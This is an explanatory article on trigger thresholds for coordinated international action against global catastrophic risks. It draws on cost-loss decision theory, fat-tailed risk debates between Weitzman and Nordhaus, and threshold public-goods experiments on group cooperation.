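# Trigger thresholds for coordinated international action on global catastrophic risks

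## What a trigger threshold is, and what counts as a global catastrophe

In January 2025 astronomers calculated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a more than 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of asteroid observers, had agreed years earlier to issue a warning at that level. On 29 January it sent the United Nations *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance at 1.3 per cent. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs then notified every member state, the first time an asteroid had led it to do so, according to Kofler in *Near Earth Asteroids*.

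A trigger threshold is a level, set in advance, at which states must take a specified joint action or at least consider it. Such thresholds matter most for global catastrophic risks, which are possible events that would do very serious harm to people across the world. The Global Challenges Foundation says in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* that joint action is needed because no country can protect its citizens from such events alone.

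Every trigger threshold has five parts: the quantity someone watches, the level, the decider, the consequence and the exit rule. The threshold used for the asteroid 2024 YR4 applies to any object larger than about 10 metres. The quantity was the calculated probability of impact, and the level was 1 per cent. The decider was IAWN, which relied on figures from three computing centres. The consequence was only a notice, not a space mission. The exit rule was a second notice once the probability fell back below 1 per cent, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) followed on 24 February.

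A trigger can fail at any of its five parts. If nobody has named a decider, governments will argue about who may say that the level has been reached. If nobody has settled the consequence, the trigger only gives a warning. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which pays for some humanitarian work before a forecast shock arrives, settles the consequence more fully than most schemes do. Officials design the activities in advance, and the fund and other donors commit the money in advance too. The exit rule is easy to forget, but without one, emergency measures can outlast the emergency, and a government that foresees this has a good reason to oppose the trigger from the start.

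### Kinds of trigger

A trigger can be based on the probability of the disaster, as the asteroid warning is. Probability is the most direct quantity to act on, but nobody can calculate the odds of a war or an engineered disease from laws of motion, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact. A trigger can also be based on harm already done, such as the number of people who have died or lack food, or on a particular event, such as a nuclear test. Or it can be based on a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for a risk that can't be measured. For example, the computing power used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a proxy for how dangerous the model might be.

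Triggers also differ in how much they rely on someone's judgement at the time. A formula trigger fires when published data meet a formula. PreventionWeb, a UN information site on disasters, gives the example of a storm forecast: once the predicted wind speed reaches an agreed figure, responders begin actions that are already planned, agreed and funded. A declared trigger fires when a named person or body judges that stated criteria are met. The best known is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alert that the Director-General of the World Health Organization declares.

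Triggers based on a formula and triggers based on judgement are open to different kinds of pressure. Lobbying can't change a measured wind speed, but a formula can't account for anything missing from its data, and anyone who controls the data can distort the result. A Director-General can consider things that no formula includes, but can also hesitate or give in to a government that fears for its trade. Triggers often combine formula and judgement. The asteroid warning was close to a formula, but the space agencies that received it had to judge what to do next, and concluded that it was too early to plan a mission.

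People choose a trigger threshold, whereas a tipping point is a level in nature or in a technical system beyond which harm follows by itself. Writers on risk often confuse the two, and the clearest account of how they relate comes from wildlife management. *Structured decision making as a conceptual framework to identify thresholds for conservation* (Martin, Runge and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. An ecological threshold is a value at which a small change alters how the system behaves, as when slightly different rainfall turns desert grassland into shrubland. A utility threshold is a value at which people start to care much more about the outcome. A decision threshold is a value at which managers should change what they do.

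Their worked example is a wetland that holds up to 2,000 units of water. Farmers want water for irrigation, and a species of special interest needs the wetland to stay wet. The people concerned decide that the species should occupy at least 30 per cent of the suitable patches, a utility threshold that rests on their values alone. A model then predicts how each release of water will change the share of patches occupied. For every combination of water level and occupancy, the managers work out which release gives the highest total of this year's benefit and the expected benefit of later years. The decision threshold lies wherever the best release changes, say from none to some.

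Trigger thresholds are decision thresholds in this sense. Martin and colleagues argue that such levels are "neither arbitrary nor subjective", because they follow from the objectives, the available actions and the model of the system. That is a little strong, since the objectives are subjective, as the paper also states. Because the levels depend on all three, two dangers that would kill the same number of people may need quite different trigger levels if one moves faster or is harder to stop, and a level may need to change when the model improves.

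### How bad is a global catastrophe?

Nobody has settled how much harm makes a catastrophe global, and the numbers on offer lie far apart. The editors of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, gave a range and declined to draw a line within it. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would. (The lower dollar figure sometimes appears as $10 million, for instance in Patrick and Evanoff, in *Averting Global Catastrophe*, a blog post for the Council on Foreign Relations; the book's own website has billion.)

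The more common threshold today is the death of 10 per cent of the world's population. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) uses this figure, with "severe damage on a similar scale" as an alternative, and *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster office, also uses 10 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, that means 800 million deaths, eighty times the upper mark that Bostrom and Ćirković set. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the worst cases of global warming, reserves "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and uses "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10 per cent. It uses the higher threshold because humanity has lost a tenth of its population before, but never a quarter.

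The choice of threshold determines whether anyone now alive has lived through a global catastrophe. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, which Stauffer and colleagues put at around 0.1 per cent of the world's population. Most of that range is above the threshold of 10 million deaths, but the share of the population killed is about a hundredth of the 10 per cent threshold. The 1918 influenza also falls short of 10 per cent, having killed perhaps 3 to 5 per cent according to ScienceAlert. The Black Death exceeds it, having killed about a fifth of humanity according to ScienceAlert, or closer to a sixth according to HuffPost. Patrick and Evanoff are unsure whether even AIDS should count, with some 35 million dead. They consider how severe an event is, how far it reaches and how long its effects last, and a slow epidemic can kill tens of millions without scoring high on all three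 at once.

Hardly anyone defends the numbers as more than a convention. Stauffer and colleagues call the 10 per cent line arbitrary, Kemp and colleagues call both of their thresholds partly arbitrary, and the Global Challenges Foundation doubts that a precise cut-off is possible or meaningful. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, object more fundamentally that a death toll measures the wrong thing. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone is far larger than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Baum and Barrett reply that this assumes the survivors would rebuild fairly quickly. If they never did, the long-run loss could be comparable to that from extinction, and a much smaller disaster with permanent effects could also matter more than its death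 toll suggests. They prefer to define a catastrophe as global when it exceeds the resilience of the whole human system, though they grant that this definition also leaves out long-term effects.

Some definitions don't use a number. GiveWell (2015) reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined global catastrophic risks as those "bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse, including human extinction. The definition Congress enacted in the U.S. Code (2022) covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The same statute limits existential risk to human extinction, whereas most writers also count the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These definitions capture what Baum and Barrett care about, but they are very hard to apply during a crisis because nobody can observe a long-term trajectory until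 long afterwards.

### Why a line for classifying disasters is a poor line for acting on them

If countries waited to act until 10 million people, or a tenth of humanity, had died, there would be little left to prevent. This is clear for an asteroid or a large nuclear war, because either would kill a great many people almost at once. Showing it for a pandemic takes some arithmetic.

Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN catalogue of 302 hazards and, with the help of an expert survey, identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Exponential growth is one characteristic these hazards tend to share. Suppose deaths in an epidemic double every week. The toll climbs from 10,000 to 10 million in ten weeks and reaches 800 million little more than six weeks later. No real epidemic would keep up that pace for so long, but the simple case shows how a trigger level depends on delay.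 If governments want to hold the toll to 10 million and their measures take eight weeks to work, they must start when about 39,000 people have died, or about 625,000 if the measures take four weeks. The 10 million is a utility threshold, the outcome governments care about. The trigger level is far lower and depends on the growth rate and the speed of the response.

Martin and colleagues found the same confusion among conservation managers, who often treat a shrinking population as both the outcome to avoid and the signal to act. The managers wait for a statistically significant decline, so they act late. When Martin and colleagues calculate the decision threshold properly, action usually comes well before the population starts to fall.

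So a trigger based on measured harm can work if it is set at a level reached early on the curve. The severity cut-offs instead help identify which dangers warrant a trigger. The size of the possible loss also enters the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. In the simplest model, acting is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds this ratio.

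### The case for and against fixing a level in advance

The usual argument for setting a threshold in advance is that it speeds up the response. In a guide to acting ahead of forecast hazards, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction says that such action works best when the activities, triggers and decision rules are "pre-agreed to guarantee the fast release of anticipatory finance" (UNDRR (2025)). It is also easier to find terms that look fair to all governments before a crisis, when none of them knows whether it will be among the victims or among those who pay. A known threshold may also let each government act in the expectation that the others will act too.

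Kemp and colleagues suggest a "tail risk treaty", under which states would accept stronger climate commitments that take effect only when early-warning indicators of abrupt change are triggered. A government that would refuse a costly measure today might agree to one it expects never to need. But a government that made the commitment easily, expecting never to act on it, could also be tempted to break it.

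Negotiators may, however, choose the wrong quantity for a trigger. They need one that instruments can measure and governments will accept, and it may not track the danger. *How practitioners integrate decision triggers with existing metrics in conservation monitoring* gives limited evidence of this problem from a workshop that reviewed eight monitoring programmes. Direct measures of biodiversity, such as counts of native species, were more common than indirect ones, but practitioners were less likely to link triggers to them. The sample is small, and findings about wildlife managers may not apply to governments in a crisis.

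Publishing a threshold also encourages gaming. A country close to a reporting threshold has a reason to undercount cases, and a company close to a limit on computing power has a reason to stop just short of it. Even honest parties may come to treat everything below the threshold as safe and wait until it is crossed to act. Something similar may have happened in climate research. Kemp and colleagues observe that studies have clustered around 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming, the goals in the Paris Agreement, while 3 °C and above get less attention than their likelihood warrants. They attribute this partly to the goals, and also to a professional habit of caution and the difficulty of studying extremes. The parallel is loose because the Paris goals are targets and do not trigger joint action.

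These claims about how governments and officials behave need testing. Decision theory can derive a trigger level from costs and losses, but it takes the probabilities as given and does not predict whether anyone will act when the level is reached. Laboratory experiments can show whether a known threshold helps a group cooperate, but the participants are strangers playing for small sums. Surveys and forecasts supply probabilities, but these are hard to check for a disaster without precedent. The record of triggers in use is the only direct evidence of what officials do when a level is reached, and most of it concerns dangers well short of a global catastrophe. For untried proposals, one can examine only whether the design has all five parts and whether the states that would have to act have any reason to agree to it.

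## Decision theory: how likely a disaster must be before acting pays

The cost-loss rule comes from weather forecasting, where the same people repeatedly decide whether to protect a crop or an airfield against a possible storm. Protection costs C whether or not the storm comes. Without protection, a storm causes a loss of L. If the storm has probability p, going unprotected costs p × L on average, so protection pays when p × L is greater than C. The threshold probability for acting is therefore C/L.

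Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each leave work for an hour, at $10 an hour, they lose $60 in total. A wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600, so C/L is 0.1, and the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf exceeds 10 per cent. Up to nine in ten shouts could be false, and the villagers would still lose nothing on average by answering them all.

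Few measures against a global catastrophe would prevent all of the harm. If acting costs C and prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the remaining expected loss is (1 − e) × p × L. Acting is worthwhile when e × p × L is greater than C, so the threshold probability becomes C/(eL), which doubles if the response is half as effective.

### A ladder of responses

Suppose a new virus would cost the world $20 trillion if it became a pandemic, including lost output and a monetary value for deaths. All the figures in this example are invented. Governments have three possible responses.

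| Response | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Threshold, C/(eL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing and sharing of samples | $2 billion | 5% | 0.2% |
| Making vaccine before trials are finished | $100 billion | 25% | 2% |
| Closing borders and banning gatherings | $4 trillion | 50% | 40% |

The result is a tiered threshold, with each level set by what the response costs and achieves. A single threshold for acting on a pandemic is of little use, because the probability required differs by a factor of 200 between the cheapest response and the most expensive.

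The levels also depend on each other. If testing and early vaccines have already cut the expected damage to about $14 trillion, closing borders can prevent only half of that, and its threshold rises from 40 to 56 per cent. Planners who calculate each level separately will set the threshold for the top level too low.

The threshold also depends on whose costs and losses are counted. A country that would suffer 5 per cent of the world's loss, and had to pay for the vaccine alone, would avoid only $250 billion in losses by spending $100 billion. Its threshold would be 40 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for all countries together. If the probability of disaster is between 2 and 40 per cent, the world as a whole gains from acting, but no such country gains by paying for the vaccine alone.

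### Why most alarms about rare disasters are false

Officials rarely see p. They see an alarm, such as a cluster of odd pneumonia cases, and must work out what it implies. That depends on the hit rate h (the share of real disasters that set off the alarm), the false-alarm rate f (the share of quiet periods that also set it off) and the base rate b (how often the disaster happens at all). Bayes' rule combines them:

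probability of disaster given an alarm = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

If pandemics occur in 1 per cent of years, 1,000 years would contain 10 pandemics and 990 quiet years. An alarm that catches 90 per cent of pandemics but also sounds in 5 per cent of quiet years would sound for 9 of the pandemics and in about 50 of the quiet years. Only 9 of these 59 alarms, or about 15 per cent, would be true.

An alarm that is wrong 85 per cent of the time still justifies early vaccine production, because a 15 per cent chance of a pandemic is more than seven times the level at which production is worth its cost. Governments should make the vaccine at every alarm and leave the borders open. In a year without an alarm, the chance of a pandemic drops to about 0.1 per cent, which is too low to justify even the extra testing.

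The same alarm does much worse for a rarer danger. With a base rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are true, and vaccine production no longer pays either. To make the alarm useful again, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate, since the hit rate has little room to improve. (Roulston and Smith use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that prove false, 85 per cent in the first example, and not for the 5 per cent of quiet years. People who quote such rates at each other may be talking about different things.)

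Keith and Mason (2002), in *The value in probabilities for aerodrome forecasts*, showed that the best decision threshold depends only on the costs of misses and false alarms. In the simple case, a false alarm wastes C, while a miss costs L when acting would have cost C, a difference of L − C. Acting is worthwhile when p(L − C) exceeds (1 − p)C, which again simplifies to p > C/L. The base rate doesn't change this threshold, but it affects how often the alarm should sound and who benefits most from the forecast. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a forecast has its highest relative value for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Users with a far lower ratio should always take precautions, and those with a far higher one will seldom see a forecast strong enough to act on.

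All this assumes that people respond to every alarm. Roulston and Smith instead modelled compliance that fell as false alarms became more common. When the cost-loss ratio was close to zero and compliance rose in step with the warning level, it was best to warn at a probability of 58 per cent. The UK Met Office was then using 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather. With a public more tolerant of false alarms and a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent, the best level was about 30 per cent, and warning at that level instead of at 1 per cent cut the expected cost by more than half.

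This is a weak argument for setting high triggers for global catastrophes, though governments that dislike acting could use it. When confident forecasts were rare and the public ignored everything short of near certainty, raising the trigger level saved less than 5 per cent in the model, because so few warnings were confident enough for anyone to heed. Roulston and Smith also had to assume how compliance depends on false alarms, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood. They prefer forecasters to publish the probability and leave the decision to others. Under a treaty, that would mean governments set the trigger level in advance and scientists report the probability.

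### Acting now or waiting to learn more

The cost-loss rule treats the decision as now or never. Often officials can wait for a laboratory result, and then the comparison changes. Suppose the result would settle whether the danger is real. Acting now wastes C if it isn't, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting adds some extra loss, D, if it is, which has probability p. Acting now is better when pD exceeds (1 − p)C, or when

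p > C / (C + D)

If waiting does no harm, D is zero and officials should wait until they are sure. If waiting would make the response worthless, D equals eL − C and the formula reduces to the simple rule, C/(eL). For any D between these two values, the probability needed to justify acting is higher than the simple rule gives.

When harm doubles at a fixed rate, D, the loss added by waiting, grows quickly with the length of the wait. Suppose a response costs $1 trillion and would prevent $10 trillion of loss if it began today, so that the now-or-never threshold is 10 per cent. Suppose also that $0.5 trillion of damage can no longer be prevented, and that this amount doubles every week. Waiting one week then adds $0.5 trillion of loss, and acting at once is better than waiting only if the probability of disaster is above 67 per cent. The threshold falls to 40 per cent for a two-week wait, 22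 per cent for three weeks and 12 per cent for four. Waiting for a test is therefore usually worthwhile if it takes a few days, but hardly so if it takes a month.

A commitment to stop if a test comes back negative can justify starting the response much earlier, at a lower probability of disaster. For example, governments might be able to start now, call the response off after a week if the result is negative, and lose only $50 billion. The probability needed to justify acting before the result of a one-week test would then fall from 67 to 9 per cent.

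Irreversible harm is the usual reason for not waiting, but the response may be irreversible too. Weitzman (2009) makes this point about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Letting greenhouse gases build up might turn out to be a hugely expensive mistake, and so might investing in clean technology that proves partly unnecessary. Climate change is slow, which leaves time to learn, but the climate takes centuries to respond fully to emissions, so much of the damage may be unavoidable before anyone has learned enough.

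### Fat tails

So far L has been a single number, but a real danger has a range of possible losses. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For many risks, extreme losses add little to that sum because their probability falls so fast. These risks have thin-tailed distributions, such as the bell curve. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than exponentially, and these losses can make up most of the expected loss.

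Weitzman argued that forecasts of catastrophic damage tend to have fat tails even when the process behind the damage does not. Suppose the damage follows a bell curve whose width analysts must estimate from a limited number of observations. Their forecast must include their uncertainty about the width, which turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, with almost the same middle but fat tails. As people come closer to losing everything, each remaining unit of consumption is worth more to them. This value rises exponentially with the size of the shock, while the probability of the shock falls only as a power of its size, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

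To get usable numbers, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, linked to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. In one example, a society values its survival at 1,000 times its current consumption and faces a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If each further sacrifice is more painful than the last, this justifies spending 83 per cent of consumption. C/L is a poor guide on this scale because it treats every dollar as equally painful to give up. Simply multiplying the probability by the value of survival would justify spending five times current consumption, which is impossible.

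In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. People's aversion to losing consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be very fat. In a simplified version, the expected value becomes infinite only if a coefficient of risk aversion is at least 1 + k, where k measures how fast the tail thins out. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on which disasters he included. If k is 3, risk aversion must be at least 4, which he thought was higher than people normally show.

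That part of the reply is open to doubt. Martin and Pindyck (2015) report in *Averting Catastrophes* that studies in finance and macroeconomics put the same coefficient between 2 and 5, or even higher. A ruined country can also trade with its neighbours or accept their aid, which a ruined world could not, so national disasters may understate the tail for global ones.

Nordhaus is more convincing on the climate figures. Weitzman had used 22 studies to estimate roughly a 5 per cent chance that warming would eventually pass 10 °C and a 1 per cent chance that it would pass 20 °C, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus showed that averaging the extreme percentiles of separate studies exaggerates the chance of extreme warming, and used ice-core records to argue that each doubling of carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12 °C of warming. The wider dispute has continued,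 and Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor, quoted by The Intercept, consider models of the kind Nordhaus built "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk".

Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to any particular formula. The basic idea still holds when the expected loss is not infinite. Any cap on the loss gives a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

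For someone setting a trigger, the most practical idea in the exchange is a test Nordhaus proposes. The analyst works out the best policy while ignoring every earthquake rarer than once in 100 years, then repeats the work with cut-offs of 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the policy stops changing as rarer earthquakes are included, the tail does not prevent a stable answer. If it keeps changing, the calculation has no stable answer, and the threshold will be a judgement about the worst case. Nordhaus adds that a terrible tail need not affect the decision at all. If no available measure would stop the worst asteroids, e is zero for them, and they do not affect the choice however much damage they would do.

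### Several catastrophes at once

The C/L test is applied to one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck show that this fails when the dangers, or the measures against them, are large compared with the economy. In their simplest example, two identical catastrophes are certain to strike at a later date, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up as much as 40 per cent of its consumption to avert either one, and doing so costs 35 per cent, so each project is worthwhile on its own. But averting both is worth only 60 per cent, less than the sum of their separate values. Once society has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth 33 per cent of the remaining consumption, less than the 35 per cent it costs. The best choice is therefore to avert only one of the two identical catastrophes.

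Other dangers can also have the opposite effect, making it more valuable to avert a catastrophe. Averting one of these catastrophes is worth 40 per cent of consumption when the others exist, but would be worth 33 per cent if it were the only one. The other threats make the future poorer, so each loss hurts more. In a summary of the work, the American Economic Association gives the example of asteroid defence, which loses some of its value once climate change is no longer a threat.

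Martin and Pindyck then tried rough figures for seven dangers. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it was best to avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a coefficient of 4, climate joined the list, and bioterrorism and storms dropped off. They call the inputs speculative and regard the coefficient as a choice for policymakers. The list changes too much with that one choice to settle which dangers deserve a trigger.

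Their projects are permanent taxes of 1 to 4 per cent of consumption, whereas the cost of a triggered response is paid only if the trigger fires. For the cheap tiers of the pandemic ladder, the interaction is negligible and C/(eL) remains a fair guide. At the top of the ladder the interaction matters, so if the world is already paying for one $4 trillion emergency, the probability of disaster should have to be higher before it starts paying for another.

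### When the loss is human extinction

For extinction, L depends mostly on whose lives count. If preventing a death is valued at an illustrative $5 million, eight billion deaths make L equal to $40 quadrillion, and a $1 trillion measure that removed the danger would pay at any probability above 1 in 40,000. Counting future people lowers the threshold. Baum and Barrett note that Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If eight billion people were alive throughout and each lived for 80 years, that would come to 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and the threshold would fall to about 1 in 500 billion. Baum and Barrett go further, arguing that as long as nobody can rule out an infinitely valuable future, the expected loss is infinite and the threshold is zero.

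Discounting, which gives less weight to later losses, by contrast raises the threshold. At 5 per cent a year, a loss a century away counts for less than a hundredth of its size, so the threshold rises more than a hundredfold. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a baseline rate of zero, on the grounds that the usual 3 to 8 per cent is far larger than the yearly risk of catastrophe and so makes human survival look unimportant.

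A threshold of 1 in 500 billion excludes almost nothing. It would justify spending a trillion dollars to prevent even a far-fetched route to extinction, and no evidence could distinguish a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller. Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. With the utility function that Weitzman used, and no floor under consumption, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

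Nordhaus proposes treating extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on avoiding a death. This avoids the worst absurdities of an infinite value, but someone still has to choose the finite one, and for extinction that choice more or less determines how likely the disaster must be before acting pays.

Baum and Barrett propose ranking measures by how much each one reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar, which avoids having to put a value on preventing extinction. If $1 billion spent on disease surveillance cuts the risk by 1 in a million, and $1 billion spent on something else cuts it by 1 in 10 million, surveillance ranks first however bad extinction would be, because the severity is the same in both calculations and cancels out. A government with a fixed budget can then pick the best set of measures it can afford, and far-fetched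 schemes are rejected because there is always a better use for the money. The method doesn't determine how large the budget should be, and it treats all catastrophes as equally severe, as Baum and Barrett acknowledge. Still, it requires less agreement among negotiators than the alternatives, since they don't have to settle how much the distant future is worth.

Others would ignore any risk below some floor, say 1 in a million. Most people do this already. The Harvard Crimson reports that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner remarked that people who would want a fortune to play Russian roulette would accept a minuscule risk of death without compensation, because they have trouble grasping such small numbers. This explains the habit but doesn't justify it. Weitzman objects that a cut-off is safe only when the probability distribution has a thin tail. Whether a risk falls below the floor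 also depends on the period over which it is measured, since a 1 in a million chance each day becomes a chance of nearly 4 per cent over a century. The best defence of a floor is that estimates below a certain level are noise.

### Expected value, precaution and tolerable risk

Posner was an early defender of using expected value for catastrophes. His 2004 book *Catastrophe* covered asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) summarises his argument: all four deserve more effort than they get, and a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis can usefully assess them. The Center for Effective Government notes that Posner also recognised the problems of unknowable probabilities and incalculable benefits.

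In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible. He says people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. He does not call for precaution against every risk because, as he points out in *Paralyzing Principle*, every option carries risks, so a rule forbidding all of them would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

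Industrial safety regulators use limits on tolerable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The upper limit applies whatever it costs to meet. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

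Different decision rules can lead to different choices about the same danger. Suppose a disaster would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and a response costing $1 trillion a year would halve the risk. If each life is valued at $5 million, the expected-value threshold for acting is a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year. Suppose also that experts disagree about the annual probability, with equal support for 1 in 500, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. An official who uses the middle estimate will not act, but one who guards against the worst credible estimate, as a precautionary rule suggests, will act.

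But an expected-value calculation should use the average of the three estimates, not the middle one. That average is about 1 in 1,350, which is above the threshold, so someone applying Posner's method carefully would also act. Much of the apparent difference between expected value and precaution comes from using a best guess instead of an average. The two approaches still differ when nobody can assign weights to the estimates. One precautionary rule for that case, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin has no probability threshold, and it gives no guidance when the worst outcome of the response is also catastrophic.

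The industrial limit on each person's risk, 1 in 10,000 a year, gives another threshold. If a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk is a tenth of the disaster's probability, so the limit corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The danger, at 1 in 1,350, is just below that. But the same regulator has suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for single accidents that kill 50 people or more. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 80 billion for 800 million deaths. Negotiators could cite industrial practice for either threshold, and the two differ by a factor of 80 million.

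Cost also affects the rules differently. If the response cost a hundredth as much, the expected-value threshold would drop to 1 in 200,000, but the upper limit on tolerable risk would not change. A fixed limit makes most sense for a danger that somebody creates and can be ordered to stop, such as a chemical plant. Nobody creates the danger from an asteroid, so the decision has to take into account the cost of deflecting it.

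## Game theory and laboratory experiments: whether a known threshold helps groups cooperate

The pandemic vaccine that no country would pay for alone is a free-rider problem. Economists study such problems with public-goods games, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) uses a simple version as its baseline. Four players each receive 20 units, and the experimenters multiply the total contributions by 1.6 and divide the result equally. A player who contributes one unit gets back only 0.4, so each player does best by contributing nothing. Yet if all four contributed everything, each would end up with 32 units instead of 20.

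A threshold changes the problem. In a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, without talking to the others. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose all of it with a probability that the experimenters announce at the start. When that probability is 90 per cent, a player can expect the following:

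| The player pays | If the other five pay €100 in total | If the other five pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €20 for certain | €2 on average |
| Nothing | €4 on average | €4 on average |

Each player does best by paying if the others pay and by keeping the money if they don't. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player can gain by changing course alone: everyone pays €20, or nobody pays anything. All six players prefer the first, so they face a coordination problem in which each needs confidence that the others will pay.

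Reaching the target can be an equilibrium only if the risk of loss is high enough. With a 10 per cent risk, members of a group that pays nothing keep €36 each on average, compared with €20 in a group that pays. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that the risk must be at least 50 per cent for such an equilibrium to exist. This minimum is again the cost-loss ratio, since each player pays €20 to protect €40.

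Milinski and colleagues ran the game with ten groups of students at each of three levels of risk. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent and none when it was 10 per cent. Not paying was sensible at 10 per cent, and at 50 per cent paying and not paying were worth the same on average, so only the five failures at 90 per cent need explaining.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) extended the argument to countries. Each country in the model benefits from every other country's emission cuts, pays a rising cost for its own, and suffers an extra loss, X, if total cuts fall short of a known threshold. In one example, 20 countries must cut 600 units in total, or 30 each. A country that cuts its 30 units gets benefits worth 600 at a cost of 450, a net gain of 150. If it cuts only one unit while the others cut 30 each,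 its net gain is 570.5 minus X. It will therefore cut its full 30 units only if X is at least 420.5.

In this example, the countries as a group gain from avoiding the catastrophe if the loss it would cause, X, is at least 50. If X is between 50 and 420.5, they all want to avoid the catastrophe, but each still has a reason to cheat. A known threshold therefore solves the free-rider problem only when the loss is severe, here more than eight times the level at which avoiding the catastrophe becomes worthwhile.

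### When nobody knows where the line is

In these models, the threshold is a tipping point that people must locate and cannot choose. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when its location is uncertain. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student €31. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Players made nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would buy, then bought chips once. Each player would end up with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and €16 if nobody bought any.

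In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after the players had bought their chips. Buying one fewer expensive chip saved a player €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05, and raised the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That added risk cost the player €0.15 on average, so free riding paid again. It still cost the group more than the player saved, because all ten players bore the added risk.

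Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20 but the threshold is fixed at 150, a group that stops at 149 still suffers the whole loss.

| What the players did not know | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The location of the line | 0 of 10 | 77 |
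| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

With a known line, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18 per cent when only the line was uncertain. In each of the two groups that failed with a known line, a single player had bought far fewer chips than pledged. Players facing an uncertain line also proposed higher group targets, about 166 chips on average, and then bought about half that number. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute.

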